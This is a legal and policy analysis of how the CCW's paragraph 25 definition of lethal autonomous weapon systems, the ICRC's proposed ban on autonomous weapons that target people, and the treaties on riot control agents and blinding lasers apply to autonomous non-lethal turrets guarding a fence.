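In den Bosch explained how he understood the paragraph shortly before the group adopted it. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. He said the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its intended purpose or main function, and that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them. He added that sub-paragraph 25(b) is based on the system's effects, and that any system with the capability is included when someone uses it. Only Türkiye spoke after him, and it did not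 dispute this reading.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success because it describes such systems in detail but leaves key questions open. One of them concerns the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without the data. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means much the same. Sari doubts this and thinks that parts of a loose network may now count as a weapon system merely because they could contribute to an attack.

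### A gas turret and a gun turret under paragraph 25

Suppose the turret at the fence finds and fires at people without an operator, but carries only a tear gas launcher. Whether paragraph 25 covers it depends on what "capable" means. Tear gas occasionally kills, so if a remote possibility of death is enough, the turret is a lethal autonomous weapon system. But nearly every other weapon would also meet that test, so the words about loss of life would exclude almost nothing. If death has to be an ordinary result of using the weapon, the turret is not covered.

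The narrower reading seems more natural, and most governments would probably adopt it for tear gas. A heat beam is even harder to describe as capable of killing, since it very rarely injured volunteers in tests. The gas used in Moscow would count under either reading, whatever its makers intended. At least In den Bosch's statement prevents a supplier from settling the matter by showing that it designed the product to be non-lethal.

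Paragraph 25 clearly covers a turret that carries both gas and a machine gun, even when it uses only gas, because it can kill. A commander can't take it out of the definition by ordering "gas only", because the order doesn't change what the turret can do.

A turret whose single barrel accepts both sponge rounds and live ones is harder to classify. When loaded with sponge rounds, it might be able to kill only after a soldier swaps in live ones. The chair's emphasis on capability favours counting it anyway, but a government that wanted to keep it out of the rules would argue that the loaded ammunition is part of the system. (The turrets at Hebron and Aroub don't raise this problem, since an operator picks each target.) Sari's point about networks also complicates the case of the gas turret. If its camera can pass an intruder's position to a machine gun down the line, the camera may belong to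 a lethal system even though the turret does not.

The December draft would, among other things, require limits on the area, duration and number of a covered system's engagements, and a way to switch the system off in time. Governments should also review any modification with a significant impact on a system's "anticipated effects". Replacing a gas launcher with a machine gun would clearly qualify, whereas the Pentagon's list of changes that call for a new senior review does not mention the effector. These measures would not cover a turret outside the definition, but the law of war would, because it applies to every weapon.

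None of this binds anyone yet. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations, and said the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

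Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the CCW's 128 members met in November but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### The Red Cross proposal to ban weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) divides autonomous weapons by target rather than by lethality. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), calls for a ban on any that are "designed or used to apply force against persons". The ban would include autonomous non-lethal weapons, because tear gas and heat beams apply force. Systems that attack objects could still be used, within limits, if they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships.

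The ICRC's draft rule is narrower than that, perhaps by accident. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, proposes a new paragraph banning "LAWS" that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording is close to the definition in the Mine Ban Treaty. But the paper does not mention non-lethal force, and it uses "LAWS" as paragraph 25 defines it, which the group had not finished rewriting. If governments added this ban to the text they adopted in September, it would forbid an autonomous machine gun aimed at people and probably allow an autonomous heat beam.

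The ICRC's main reason for the ban is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier may be a lawful target as he runs forward and protected once he is wounded or surrenders. There is no agreed sign for surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it only as a request to talk. A sensor may also have trouble distinguishing a man who is laying down his rifle and raising his hands from one who is about to raise his rifle to his shoulder.

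It can also be hard to tell from camera footage whether a civilian may be attacked, because the answer can depend on his motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for his own gain keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy may lose it for as long as he is taking part in hostilities.

The person who switches the system on can't make these judgments either, because he doesn't know who will set it off, or when. He would have to be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the system's area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC also warns that large numbers of such weapons might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on denying quarter. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might also adopt them.

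These arguments do not all apply equally to non-lethal weapons. If a turret hits a surrendering soldier with a heat beam, that is a bad mistake, but he survives and can still surrender, so the worry about denying quarter largely disappears. The worry about policing remains in full, because police may not use even mild force unless they need to. Judging everyone in advance also remains difficult, though an error does much less harm.

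A ban based on targets does have a practical advantage, because nobody can get around it by changing the ammunition. An inspector who knows that a turret selects people as targets by itself doesn't need to check whether it holds sponge rounds or live ones, or argue about how often tear gas kills.

### Replies to the proposed ban

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that these weapons have big advantages in reducing harm under the law of war. The ICRC (2026) takes the opposite view in an advocacy paper, pointing out that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. Neither claim does much to settle whether these weapons reduce harm, because Russia gave no figures for weapons that aim themselves, and most of the destruction in the wars the ICRC describes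 came from bombs and shells that people aimed.

A better reply is that some of these weapons guard places where civilians don't go. Velez-Green's case for letting the Korean sentry guns fire under supervision relied on the border being closed to everyone but soldiers, which nearly removes the problem of telling civilians from fighters. Surrender is still a problem, but engineers can work on it, and the makers of the SGR-A1 claimed that it could recognise raised hands. The ICRC writes that a machine "is unable to reliably interpret context", but that may not stay true for long, given how fast recognition software is improving. The ICRC's point about what the commander doesn't know will hold for longer, because even with better software he won't know in advance who will walk up to the fence.

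The most relevant objection to banning autonomous non-lethal weapons is that a ban might leave only lethal ones in use. An army that couldn't let a turret fire gas or rubber bullets on its own would still have to guard its fences. The ban would allow an operator to control the same turret, but staffing that post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people after allowing for leave and sickness. An army short of people might instead send a patrol with rifles or, if its country has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, lay mines.

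In the invented example of the fence, going back to the gun from a launcher used 200 times a year would cause between two and three more deaths a year but spare 39 people a wrongful injury or fright. A government that cares most about preventing deaths therefore has a reason to exempt the launcher from the ban.

The ICRC's proposal would also ban autonomous guns, so lethal machines wouldn't be the only ones left guarding the fence. The danger is that people with lethal weapons would replace milder machines, which depends on what each army would do without the launcher. One operator on duty might cover five turrets at a quiet fence, which brings total staffing down to one person per turret. The launcher's advantage disappears if a commander who thinks it harmless lets it fire a thousand times a year.

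An exemption for non-lethal systems would have to be narrow. If it depended on ammunition, an army could build thousands of turrets that select human targets by themselves, then switch them to lethal rounds in an afternoon. It would be safer to exempt only devices that physically can't fire anything lethal, such as a heat beam or a sprayer. Paragraph 25 already comes close to creating such an exemption, although nobody in Geneva seems to have presented it that way.

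The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has limited support so far. Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 12 submissions to the UN secretary-general that mentioned the need for such a ban, compared with 36 that supported a standard of human control. The September report did not include the ban. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law and policy blog, urges governments to return to the proposal.

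### Tear gas and blinding lasers

The delegations that wanted to drop "lethal" were right that the law of war doesn't rank weapons by how often they kill. In two cases it forbids a non-lethal effect even where a soldier may lawfully shoot to kill.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to use tear gas and other riot control agents as a method of warfare. It defines these agents as chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Members may still use them for law enforcement, including riot control.

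The main reason for the ban is the risk of escalation. Soldiers who see a cloud drifting toward them can't tell at once whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and they may respond with something worse. In the First World War, armies used irritants for months before Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Another reason is that armies can use non-lethal gas to add to lethal force instead of replacing it. American troops in Vietnam used tear gas to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels, which made them easier to shoot or bomb.

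As a result, the lawful effect depends on who is at the fence. The table assumes a base in a country at war.

| Person at the fence | Tear gas | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier on a raid | Forbidden as a method of warfare | Lawful unless he surrenders or can no longer fight |
| Thief with no part in the war | Lawful if the situation requires it | Lawful only against a serious threat to life |
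| Lost shepherd | Hard to justify | Unlawful |

The soldier and the thief may both be men with wire cutters. If the software mistakes the thief for a soldier and shoots him, the army has killed someone it was allowed, at most, to gas. If it mistakes the soldier for a thief and gasses him, he survives, but the army may have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. A rule of using gas before the gun sounds humane but could be unlawful against the enemy soldiers the gun is meant to stop.

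The United States reads the ban more loosely than many other members do, holding that certain defensive uses of riot control agents are not a method of warfare. In Executive Order 11850 of 1975, President Gerald Ford gave up the first use of these agents in war "except in defensive military modes to save lives". His examples include controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrew, protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances and terrorists, and responding to attackers who use civilians as a screen. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to leave the order in place.

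The human screen is the most persuasive case. If fighters walk toward the base behind a row of villagers, it seems perverse to let the guards fire into the group, within the limits on civilian harm, but forbid them to use gas. The objection is that exceptions tend to grow, and that enemy soldiers can't tell a defensive cloud from an offensive one. Even under the American reading, Ford's order requires the president's approval in advance, so a commander could not add the exception to a turret's settings on his own authority. The software would also have to recognise a human screen before applying the exception.

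The ban on tear gas in war limits the commander more than the designer. A company may build a tear gas turret and sell it for riot control, but a commander who uses it against enemy troops breaks the law. Designers are more restricted with sleeping gases like the one used in Moscow. These are also banned in war, and in 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by vote that spraying them into the air is not consistent with law enforcement either.

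This also makes the gap in paragraph 25 less important for tear gas than it first appears. In war the Convention already forbids using the gas to fight, and the CCW does not govern policing in peacetime. The gap is most likely to matter for weapons with no treaty of their own, such as heat beams and acoustic devices.

The other non-lethal effect is blindness. Protocol IV of the CCW, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Members may not transfer them to anyone. The ICRC often cites the protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon before its use spreads.

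The law of war allows soldiers to kill or wound an enemy to stop him, but prohibits injuries that go beyond what stopping him requires. This principle supports the ban on lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Temporarily dazzling a soldier would stop him aiming, and blinding him permanently does little more for the attacker. Bullets blind and cripple people too, but a laser built to destroy eyesight blinds nearly everyone it hits. Many soldiers would still rather be blind than dead, so the ban would be harder to defend if blinding lasers reliably replaced rifles. But armies would more likely have used both, since a blinded soldier is easy to shoot.

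Protocol IV limits the designer first, so a company that builds a turret with a warning dazzler may not add a setting meant to blind, even if a commander wants one. Unlike paragraph 25, this ban depends on what a system was designed to do. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of a lawful use of lasers, such as attacking optical equipment.

The commander has a separate duty to take all feasible precautions against blinding people permanently, including training the troops who use lasers. A dazzler that causes only glare at 300 metres may damage an eye at 10 metres, so the commander may need to set a minimum range. An automated turret would need that range in its software and would have to measure the distance to the shepherd's face before switching the beam on.
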